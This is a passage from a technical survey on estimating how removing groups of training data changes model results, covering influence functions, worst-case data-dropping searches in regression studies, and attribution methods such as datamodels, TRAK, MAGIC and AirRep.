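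They also tested whether a larger spread indicates a larger error. For each of 100 test cases, they ranked 100 random groups by spread and by the squared error of group influence. With 1% of the data removed, the median rank correlation was 0.865 for logistic regression on dogs and fish, 0.701 for the digit network and 0.525 for ResNet-9. With 50% removed, all three correlations were below 0.15. The spread is therefore a useful sign of error only when the random groups are small.

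Giving each cluster its own multiplier, as in the correction described in the previous section, brought the predictions closer to the reference values. The table shows the median R²:

| Model and share removed | Group influence | One multiplier | Two clusters | Correction in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Digit network, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
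| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

A single multiplier produces most of the improvement for the two networks, while the clusters contribute more for logistic regression. Rank correlations were already at least 0.98 without correction.

All of these comparisons measured how well the estimates match the proximal Bregman response function, which describes removal while holding the network's other outputs and its parameters near their trained values. None of them retrained the network without the group, so the results don't show what would happen if someone did.

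The groups were also random, and the spread can mislead for groups with a common theme. The fifty copies in the earlier example have identical points, so their spread is zero, yet the plain sum is only half the Newton estimate. A small spread shows that a group's members act alike, but that is when redundancy can make the sum most wrong.

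## Finding the smallest group that changes a result

One can also start from a conclusion, such as the sign of a coefficient, and look for the fewest training examples whose removal would overturn it. Hu and colleagues study a closely related problem, most influential subset selection, which means finding the group of at most k examples whose removal raises f the most. Solving it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the conclusion fails gives the smallest group. Most of this work concerns linear regression in economics and medicine, where a whole study may depend on one coefficient.

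Trying every group is rarely possible. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, consider a trial with 16,500 households and groups of 16, about 0.1% of the data. At one second per regression, testing all the groups would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. Even with small data sets, the search soon becomes too slow as the groups get larger. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that at a millionth of a second per group, checking every group of 10 among 100 observations takes about 200 days, and checking every group of 11 takes about four and a half years.

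A group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, so finding the group with the highest predicted effect doesn't require a search through possible groups. Fitting the model once, scoring each of the n training examples and sorting the scores is enough.

### The robustness metric

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, built a test for published studies on this shortcut. They call it the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, and it has five steps:

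1. Choose a target f and a threshold Δ so that the conclusion fails once f has risen by Δ. To test the sign of a positive coefficient θ̂, let f be −θ and Δ be θ̂. To test whether the coefficient is statistically significant, let f be minus the lower end of its 95% confidence interval.
2. Fit the model once and compute each observation's influence on f.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Add them up from the top until the total exceeds Δ. The observations counted so far are the proposed group. If the positive scores run out first, the result is "NA".
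5. Remove the group and refit the model.

The refit is exact, so if the conclusion fails, removing the group does overturn it, even if the scores were rough. If the conclusion survives, removing another group of the same size might still overturn it, so the test can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust.

Broderick and colleagues applied it to three bodies of work. In Oregon, a lottery gave low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In Mexico, the Progresa programme gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages, and researchers also measured spending by their ineligible neighbours. Seven trials in different countries tested wider access to small loans. The table gives some of the results, with each estimate in its study's own units and its standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) in parentheses:

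| Study and outcome | Observations | Estimated effect | Removed to change the sign | Removed to lose significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 | 100 |
| Medicaid, days of good mental health | 21,601 | 2.08 (0.64) | 123 | 42 |
| Cash transfers, poor households | about 10,500 | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 | 435 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households | about 4,300 | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 | 3 |
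| Small loans in Mexico, profit | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | not significant |
| Small loans in Mongolia, profit | about 960 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | not significant |

Refitting confirmed every change in the table. The Mexican household whose removal flips the sign has a score of 4.95, so the predicted effect without it is +0.40, and the refit gives the same figure. Removing 15 Mexican households changes the estimate to +7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, a significant result in the opposite direction. The results for poor households in the cash-transfer study are much more robust, since reversing the sign requires removing 6.6% of the data.

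Predictions for other quantities can be badly wrong. In a more complex model of all seven loan trials, Broderick and colleagues tried to lower a parameter that measures how much the effect varies between countries. They predicted that removing 0.5% of the data would lower the parameter's logarithm from −2.3 to −4.1, but when they refit the model without that data, it rose to −0.15.

### When sorting misses the group

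Sorting can fail on a dataset of just seven points. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to A = (4, 6), B = (4, 5), C = (2, 7) and four points at (1, −4.5). The slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 40/40 = 1. The goal is to make the slope negative by removing as few points as possible.

| Removed | Slope predicted by influence | Slope predicted by adding exact separate effects | Actual slope |
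|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 | 0.22 | −4.50 |

Ranked by influence, C is first and A is second. Ranked by the exact effect of removing each example alone, which accounts for leverage, A is first and C is second. Both rankings put A and C in the top two, but removing that pair leaves the slope positive. Removing A and B reverses its sign.

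A and B have the same x, so removing only one does little because the other keeps the slope high. Statisticians call this masking. Together they account for 80% of the curvature, and removing both lowers the slope by 1.5, five times the sum of their influences. This is the amplification that Hu and colleagues describe. The robustness metric would return "NA" here, because only A, B and C have scores in the right direction and removing all three lowers the predicted slope only to 0.45.

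The opposite error is also possible, because removing a high-scoring example can undo part of the change caused by removing another, as with the leftmost of the five points in the previous section. If f is the training loss of an unpenalized model, its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every example scores zero and the examples can't be ranked.

Huang and colleagues looked for such failures in data that could plausibly arise in practice. They placed one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) beside 1,000 ordinary points with a downward trend. The fitted slope is nearly +1, and without the outlier it is nearly −1. But the outlier pulls the line so close that its residual is almost zero, so an ordinary point comes first in the influence ranking. Ranking points by the exact effect of removing each one alone solves that case, but it fails when ten outliers are close together. With 1,000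 ordinary points and ten outliers, the slope is 0.52, and removing the outliers changes it to −0.99. The top ten points in both rankings are a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing them doesn't change the slope's sign.

Real data gave similar results. In a set of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mice, removing 172 reverses the association between two genes. Removing 656 measurements chosen by either ranking does not reverse it. In a sample of 340 house sales, removing three houses with swimming pools reverses the estimated effect of pool area on price, and neither ranking finds that group.

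### Removing one example at a time

A greedy search handles masking better. It removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recomputes every remaining example's effect, and repeats. With the seven points, it removes A first, which lowers the slope to 0.67. Removing C next would lower the slope to 0.10, while removing B would lower it to −0.50, so the search removes B and finds the right pair.

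The greedy search with exact effects passed every test that Huang and colleagues set. On 75,000 simulated observations with 50 variables, it took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for sorting by influence and about an hour for one of the more elaborate linear regression methods. Hu and colleagues compared sorting with greedy search on predicting concrete strength, classifying simulated waveforms, and recognizing digits with a small network. On average, greedy search found groups with more influence than sorting did at every group size. For the network, a full greedy search requires retraining after each removal, and they averaged over five models to reduce training noise, so they had to use an approximation that took less computation.

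Greedy search has its own weakness because it never puts an example back. If A moves down to (4, 5.5) and B moves up to the same point, the two become exact copies. The slope is still 1, and removing both still lowers it to −0.50. But removing either copy alone now lowers the slope by only 0.25, less than the 0.28 for C. The search therefore removes C first and then one of the copies, which leaves the slope at 0.20, so it needs a third removal to change the sign.

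Huang and colleagues found failures of this kind only in data constructed to produce them. The lack of such failures in their real data sets is only limited reassurance, because they knew a small group existed there only if at least one of the methods had found it. A group that every method missed would not have been included in the comparison.

Hu and colleagues point out that Basu and colleagues' second-order estimate captures some of the amplification because it includes terms for pairs of examples, but that sorting the examples no longer finds the best group under this estimate.

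### Exact search and certificates

For a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to search exactly without listing the groups. Let r be a point's residual, its height above the fitted line. Removing a group S lowers the slope by

W(S) / G(S)

where W(S) is the sum of xr over the removed points and G(S) is the sum of x² over the points that remain. The ratio is not additive, but W and G are. To find out whether any group of size k lowers the slope by more than some amount η, one can look for the group with the largest W − ηG. Up to a constant, that is the sum of xr + ηx² over the group, so sorting finds it exactly.

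The algorithm starts with η = 0, sorts, calculates how much the selected group actually lowers the slope, and uses that amount as the next η. In the version with two copies, the first pass selects C and one copy, which lower the slope by 0.8. With η = 0.8, each copy scores 18.8 and C scores 13.2, so the second pass selects both copies, which lower the slope by 1.5. The third pass selects the same group, so the algorithm stops. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always ends with the group of that size that lowers the slope most.

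The guarantee is narrower when the regression has control variables. The method first subtracts the controls' predictions from x and y, then keeps these adjusted values fixed as it removes observations. A full refit would recompute them, so the best group might differ.

In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) show how to prove that no small group can change the result. They split the effect of removing k observations into a first-order part, whose largest value can be found by sorting, and a correction for the lost curvature. There are too many groups to calculate the correction for each one, so they derive an upper limit that holds for all groups of size k, using only inner products between pairs of observations. If the largest first-order part plus this limit is too small to change the sign, no group of size k can change it.

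If a regression has a separate coefficient for each category, such as each country, removing every observation from one category leaves its coefficient undetermined, and the limit becomes infinite. A second version of the algorithm therefore first subtracts each category's averages from the data and tracks how removals would change those averages.

They tested 14 published regressions. The table compares the smallest sign-changing groups that sorting or greedy search found with the certified minimum:

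| Regression | Observations | Smallest group found | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, last period | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

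In the second row the two numbers are equal, so the smallest group has exactly five members. In the other rows the true minimum lies between the two numbers. For the Medicaid result, it could be anywhere from 40 to 149 people, so removing ten or twenty cannot reverse the result.

The certificates hold for any data set, but Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof that the gap is narrow requires assumptions about the data, including features without heavy tails and normally distributed noise. Their method covers least-squares regression and some analyses built from it, and they leave logistic regression to future work. Memory is the main practical constraint, because the algorithm stores three tables, each with an entry for every pair of observations. According to *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), the problem is intractable in the worst case, but algorithms can still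 do well on many of the regressions that people run in practice.

### What such a group explains

If removing a small group of examples overturns a conclusion, the conclusion depends on few data. The group does not have to account for most of the estimate. Without the three ineligible households in the cash-transfer study, the estimated effect is still 16.3, about three quarters of its former size, but it is no longer significant. The rest of a model may change even less, since the group is chosen only for its effect on f. The search also does not rule out other groups of the same size that would overturn the conclusion.

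The data in the group may also be valid. Huang and colleagues describe a sample of about 130 sparrows in which removing one bird changes the sign of the coefficient for head length. The bird may belong to another species, someone may have mistyped its measurements, or the record may be correct. The regression can't show which is true, so someone has to check the record.

Someone who can choose which data to discard can undermine a sound result, as Broderick and colleagues acknowledge, and their analysis lets us estimate how easily. If the influence scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average about 2.66 standard deviations above the mean, so removing them shifts the estimate by roughly 0.0266√n standard errors. That is 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 observations and almost four with 22,000. With the larger sample, an estimate three standard errors from zero, normally strong evidence,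 can change sign even if the model is correct and the data contain no errors. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks while the shift from removing 1% stays about the same.

They reply that the metric measures something different from the standard error, which describes how much the estimate would vary between random samples from one population. But people drop out of surveys for reasons that aren't random, and a policy usually applies to a population somewhat different from the one in the study. If removing 1% of the sample reverses the finding, a slightly different population might reverse it too. They recommend claiming less generality for such results rather than discarding them.

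Even with this reply, not every worst-case group is equally informative, and the size of the group matters. If scores were normally distributed, the most influential of 16,561 households would move the estimate by about 0.03 standard errors. The household in the Mexican loan trial moved it by 0.84, and removing it cut the standard error from 5.9 to 3.2. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that such extreme sensitivity is exponentially unlikely when the data are well behaved, and it advises investigating the cause whenever a handful of observations has a large effect. For the comparison of democracies and dictatorships, it finds that reversing the conclusion takes over 50% more removals with Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals. Trimming extreme values is less dependable. The original cash-transfer study had already dropped households with very high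 consumption, all of them ineligible, but the results for ineligible households were still the fragile ones.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, turn the comparison into a formal test for linear regression. They set the most influential group aside, divide the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence of a group in each block, and fit a distribution to these maxima. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a maximum at least as large as the influence of the group set aside. A large effect from a few removals may be ordinary sampling variation in heavy-tailed data but would be much more surprising in light-tailed data. One of their motivating cases is the finding, which depends on two countries, that rugged terrain holds back economic development except in Africa. A low p-value here would show that the two countries have more influence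 than chance would explain, but not that their data are wrong.

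## What group influence measures in neural networks

In linear and logistic regression, group influence approximates the effect of retraining without the group. The formula H⁻¹ Σ gⱼ also gives scores for a neural network, but its derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point with positive curvature, and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions, so it is unclear what the scores estimate.

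### Where the derivation breaks down

Many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on the starting point. A model with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two training examples, P and Q, illustrates this. The loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)² on P and ½(θ₁ − 2)² on Q. Gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), where both losses are zero. Without Q, every point with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 is a minimum, and gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1).

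Removing Q therefore changes θ₁ by −1. But the gradient of Q's loss at (2, 0) is zero, so Q's influence is zero. This would be correct if training continued from (2, 0) without Q, because the parameters would stay there.

Training also tends to stop early, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The training examples' gradients then don't add up to zero, so further training would change the parameters even with the same data.

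The Hessian has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. Away from a minimum it can also have negative curvature, which gives the predicted shift the wrong sign. Researchers therefore often replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters and so never has negative curvature. They also add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, called damping, so that H⁻¹ becomes (G + λI)⁻¹. Where the curvature is c, damping multiplies the predicted shift by c/(c + λ), so it shrinks the shift mainly in nearly flat directions.

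Finally, the formula doesn't account for the order of the training data. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0, is trained on the numbers 8, 0 and 0 once each, and moves halfway towards each number. It ends at 1 if the 8 comes first and at 4 if the 8 comes last. If the 8 has zero weight, the model stays at 0, so removing the 8 changes the final value by −1 in the first case and −4 in the second. The influence function, computed at the final parameter value, predicts changes of −2.33 and −1.33, so it wrongly predicts a larger effect when the 8 comes first.

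In 2020, Basu and colleagues tested group influence on a small network and found no significant correlation with the effect of retraining without the group, whether the groups were random or came from a single digit class. They suggested that removing a large group changes a network too much for a local approximation to be accurate.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions do estimate something accurately in neural networks, though it isn't the effect of full retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Choi and colleagues write it for a group S. With summed losses, it gives the parameters that minimize

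Σ Dᵢ(θ) − Σ ℓ(zⱼ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

where the first sum runs over all training examples, the second runs over the group, and θ̂ now stands for the trained parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the network's new output y on example i and its trained output y₀:

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ℓᵢ′(y₀)(y − y₀)

For squared error, this is half the squared change in the output. The first term therefore keeps the outputs close to their trained values, and the last term does the same for the parameters. The middle term pushes the loss on the group up.

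Without the middle term, θ̂ minimizes the expression even if training stopped early, since the other two terms are zero there and cannot be negative. Their combined curvature at θ̂ is exactly G + λI. If the middle term enters gradually, with a weight t that rises from 0 to 1, the earlier derivation gives a starting velocity of

θ′(0) = (G + λI)⁻¹ Σ gⱼ

This is the damped influence estimate. The Gauss–Newton matrix and the damping were ad hoc fixes in the original derivation, but here they follow from the definition.

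The mean of 100 numbers shows what the PBRF leaves out. Suppose that training stops when θ is still 0.5 below the mean, and that we then remove numbers averaging 4 above the mean. Without damping, the changes in θ are:

| Numbers removed | Training to the end without them | PBRF | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.460 | −0.0455 | −0.0450 |
| 25 | −0.833 | −1.500 | −1.125 |

Removing one number and then finishing the training raises θ, because the remaining training changes θ much more than the removal does. The PBRF leaves out the effect of the remaining training. When 25 numbers are removed, influence falls a quarter short of the PBRF because it ignores the curvature lost with them, just as in a fully trained model.

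Bae and colleagues divide the difference between full retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They used a small network trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits to find out when each part grows:

| Part | Source of the difference | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training continues from the trained parameters instead of starting again | more data removed |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values | stronger damping |
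| Non-convergence gap | The effect of further training drops out | shorter original training |
| Linearization error | A straight line replaces the PBRF | more data removed, a narrower network |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse | weaker damping |

The three gaps separate retraining from the PBRF, and the two errors separate the PBRF from the influence estimate. When Bae and colleagues removed single examples, the gaps accounted for most of the difference in every neural network they tested. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the true effect on test loss, for networks trained on the same tenth of MNIST:

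| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments removed only 20 random examples per network, so the individual correlations are imprecise. Training noise may also hide some real agreement with retraining, but the overall difference between the columns is too large to be due to chance.

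Some uses of influence functions still work despite this change of meaning. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to know which data the existing network is sensitive to, and the PBRF measures that. Bae and colleagues also list finding influential examples and designing data-poisoning attacks. But a company cannot use the PBRF to learn how a new network would behave if it were trained without a certain publisher's articles.

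The case for influence functions is also weaker for large groups. As more data are removed, the linearization error rises sharply, so the influence estimate differs more from the PBRF. The warm-start gap also widens, so the PBRF differs more from the result of retraining.

### Datamodels

Another approach is to retrain many times and learn the effects from the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers in four steps:

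1. Choose a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. Train a network on the subset and record the target function f for a test image.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear formula, f ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, where the sum runs over the examples in the subset.

The fitted formula is called a datamodel, and a penalty used in the fitting sets many of its weights to zero. Here f is the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' weights.

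A datamodel requires no Hessian and does not require training to reach a minimum. It describes how a training method behaves on average and does not explain a particular network.

The disadvantage is that the method requires training many models. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. Including two other subset sizes and a second data set, of satellite images, they trained nearly four million. Each network trained on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. They used the same 300,000 networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

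On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted margins and the average margins of 100 networks was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also tested non-random groups by removing, for each test image, between 10 and 1,280 training images (at most 2.6% of the data) chosen for similarity to the test image or for extreme weights. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. These figures pool groups of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

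They then used the datamodels to look for small groups that a correct prediction depends on. For about half of 300 random test images, removing some group of at most 250 training images made networks misclassify the image. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 images.

A datamodel is still additive, and its weights depend on the subsets used to fit it. In the earlier example of a thousand copies of a rule, random halves of the data contain about 500 copies, and near that number each copy adds about 0.000038 to θ. The datamodel therefore predicts that removing all the copies lowers θ by 0.038. That is about four times the influence estimate, but θ actually falls by 0.990.

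### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels also led to the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the most common test of attribution methods for neural networks. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the score, which measures how well a method's scores rank the outcomes of retraining on random subsets.

Suppose that the training set has four examples, and that a method predicts that removing them will change a test loss of 1.00 by +0.30 for A, +0.20 for B, +0.05 for C and −0.10 for D. We remove two examples at a time, retrain, and compare the results:

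| Removed | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2 | 2 |
| A and D | 1.20 | 1.22 | 3 | 4 |
| B and C | 1.25 | 1.18 | 4 | 3 |
| A and C | 1.35 | 1.40 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 1.50 | 1.90 | 6 | 6 |

Only two neighbouring ranks are swapped, so the rank correlation, and therefore the LDS, is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if the loss without A and B were 5.00, because the LDS depends only on rank order. In practice, researchers average the LDS over many test cases. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate it.

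For group influence, the main weakness of the LDS is that random subsets almost never leave out a coherent group, such as every document from one source. Suppose the thousand copies of a rule are part of a training set of 10,000 examples, and the other 9,000 have no effect on θ. A random half nearly always contains between 455 and 545 copies, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. After retraining, θ therefore nearly always stays between 0.978 and 0.982. Because θ is higher when a subset contains more copies, a method that gives every copy the same helpful score and every other example zero has a perfect LDS of 1. Influence functions score examples this way, yet they miss 99% of the effect of removing all the copies.

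A high LDS therefore shows that a method can predict the effects of small random changes in the mix of data. Testing predictions about whole sources requires removing whole sources and retraining. Few experiments on networks come close to this, although Ilyas and colleagues' targeted removals and Heo and colleagues' groups of similar examples are steps towards it.

### TRAK and its theory

TRAK was designed to approach the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer trained networks. It has four steps:

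1. Compute the gradient of the trained network's output for every training example, and treat the network as a linear model that has these gradients as its features. For a classifier, the result is a logistic regression.
2. Compress each gradient from d numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number k by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each example from the compressed logistic regression with a single Newton step.
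4. Average the scores over several trained networks, and shrink the scores so that small ones become zero.

Let φᵢ be the compressed gradient for training example i and φ_q the one for the query, which is the test input under study. Let rᵢ be the slope of the example's loss with respect to the network's output. The third step gives the score

rᵢ φ_qᵀ K⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where K is the Gauss–Newton matrix built from the compressed gradients and hᵢ is the example's leverage. (The sign is for removal, while Park and colleagues use the opposite one.) Apart from the compression, this is the rescaled influence function for logistic regression, with gradients in place of ordinary features. The score of a group is again the sum of its members' scores.

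Park and colleagues report that TRAK can match the LDS of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation on CIFAR-10 and a language task. Tong, Zou and colleagues worked out how much error each step of TRAK adds in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026). They compared two extreme cases. In one, the query is itself a training example, so that example should have a large influence on it. In the other, the query is independent of the training data. Their main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.

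Treating the network as linear causes an error about as large as the influence itself, so TRAK can't be relied on for exact rankings, but related examples still score much higher than unrelated ones. The error from the Newton step is negligible. Compression multiplies the scores of related examples by about k/d and those of unrelated examples by about √(k/d), so keeping 1% of the dimensions, for example, makes the ratio between related and unrelated scores about ten times smaller.

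Tong and colleagues simulated this with a classifier that had 200 parameters. They divided a low score among the related examples (the 5th percentile) by a high score among the unrelated ones (the 95th percentile). A ratio above 1 means that the two sets barely overlap:

| Scores | Low related ÷ high unrelated |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear model with Newton step, no compression | 1.49 |
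| Compressed to 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
| Compressed to 50% | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

The theory's reassuring result depends on each related example having a large influence. When a model learns a rule from a thousand copies, each copy has very little influence, and TRAK may not distinguish the copies from unrelated data. This fits Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, in which TRAK missed most of the responsible documents when many stated the same fact.

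### Differentiating through the training run

The effect of changing an example's weight can also be computed exactly. If the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, the weights on the examples' losses determine f. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of f with respect to these weights. It works backwards from the end of training one step at a time, adding up how the weights of the examples in each batch affected f through that step. Storing every intermediate state of a long run would take too much memory, so MAGIC stores only a few and recomputes the others as needed.

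The score for removing an example is minus this derivative. Computing it requires no Hessian, and training does not have to reach a minimum. The score also depends on when the example appears in training. In the earlier case of the numbers 8, 0 and 0, the score for removing the 8 is −1 when it comes first and −4 when it comes last, which exactly matches the actual change in both cases.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method they tested. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also accurately predicted how much the loss changed. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to TRAK because TRAK averages over networks and the test concerned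 one particular training run.

These results show that, in these settings, a network's loss is almost a linear function of the data weights when little data is removed. The earlier methods therefore performed poorly there mostly because of how they approximate the derivative. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, MAGIC's accuracy fell because the function is curved. MAGIC is also additive, so it fails on the thousand copies, as influence functions do. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it only on random subsets.

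MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the calculation has to be repeated for every target function f. On CIFAR-10, one target takes about 15 minutes, far less time than TRAK needs, but MAGIC is slower than TRAK when there are thousands of separate targets. Since f can be the average loss on a whole test set, a single calculation can score every training example, and hence every group, for its effect on that average.

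The method also requires a smooth training process, in which a slight change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and making them smooth can take work. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't account for the influence of data used in those steps.

### Learning to score a group

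Sun and colleagues trained a model, AirRep, to score whole groups of text. It turns the query x and each training example zᵢ into lists of numbers, e(x) and e(zᵢ), and gives a group the score

e(x)ᵀ Σ αᵢ e(zᵢ)

Each weight αᵢ is proportional to exp(|e(x)ᵀe(zᵢ)|), and the weights add up to 1, so examples more relevant to the query count for more. The score is not additive because the weight of one example depends on which others are in the group.

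This makes it possible to represent redundancy. If each of the thousand copies has a similarity e(x)ᵀe(zᵢ) of 5 to the query and the other 9,000 examples have a similarity of 0, the full training set scores 4.71. Removing 500 copies lowers the score only to 4.46, whereas an additive score would fall by half. Removing all the copies lowers it to 0.

To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. AirRep learned to predict which of two subsets would lead to a lower loss on a given query. They then measured the LDS on data that AirRep had not seen, and compared it with LoGra, the best of the gradient-based methods they tested:

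| Data set | AirRep | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (language tasks) | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.226 | 0.124 |
| Tulu (mixed instructions) | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe answers) | 0.461 | 0.268 |
| Average | 0.262 | 0.185 |

Over 60% of AirRep's lead comes from SafeRLHF, and on Tulu the two methods are nearly equal. AirRep started from GTE-Small, a general-purpose text encoder that averaged 0.077. Without the relevance weights, AirRep averaged 0.198, so about a third of its improvement over GTE-Small came from the weights. Once trained, AirRep was about 80 times more efficient to run than LoGra. Even with retraining for a new task included, AirRep becomes the more efficient method after about 475,000 examples.

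Sun and colleagues trained and tested AirRep on random subsets, so nobody knows whether it would predict the effect of removing a whole source as well as its formula allows. The score is a weighted average, so it stays the same if every example in a set appears twice. They tested only fine-tuning, but found that the same AirRep model also worked for language models with up to seven billion parameters.

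### From small models to large ones

If data affect small and large models in the same way, researchers can measure group effects by retraining small models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten data sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four produced by automatic selection methods. They checked whether the data sets that gave a small model a low loss on a test set did the same for the largest model.

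The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of the largest model closely, though the small models were trained with 175 times less computation. The losses of the smallest models, trained with 370 times less, still tracked the largest model's on four of six test sets, but did so less well on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models' losses could track the largest model's even when their answers were no better than chance, as on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

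This is some of the best evidence about coherent groups, because the training data differed by whole sources. However, each correlation is based on only ten data sets, and replacing all of the training data usually changes a model far more than removing one source from a mixture. The effects in small models could match those in large ones when all the data is replaced, but not when one source is removed.

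Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image networks and used them to predict the behaviour of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the large network itself and 0.19 with scores from a network a thousand times smaller. The drop was small, but both values were low. The researchers attribute the low values to imperfect estimates and randomness in training, and note that better methods might depend more on model size.

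Choosing individual training examples required a closer match in model size. Scores from smaller language models helped select data for the 760-million-parameter model, but the benefit began to shrink once the smaller model trained with a quarter as much computation.

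## Choosing groups and combining scores into a global explanation

A table of group influences for many groups and many kinds of behaviour gives a global explanation of a model. Each row is a group of training data, each column is a kind of behaviour, and each entry is the predicted change in that behaviour if the group were missing. A column shows which data a behaviour depends on, and a row shows what the model learned from one source. The influence formula doesn't specify how to divide the data into groups or how to combine scores for single examples and single test cases into one number.

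### Three sources and two behaviours

The usual target function for a behaviour is the average loss over a set Q of queries that call for it. If I(j, q) is the influence of training example j on the loss for query q, the entry for a group S is

(1/|Q|) Σ Σ I(j, q)

where the sums run over the members j of S and the queries q in Q. The entry is therefore a total on the training side and an average on the query side.

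Suppose we train a language model on textbooks, forum posts and news, then test it on arithmetic and factual questions. In this invented table, a positive number means that the source helps.

| Source | Documents | Arithmetic, total | Facts, total | Arithmetic, per 1,000 documents | Facts, per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Forum posts | 10,000 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
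| News | 4,000 | 0.00 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

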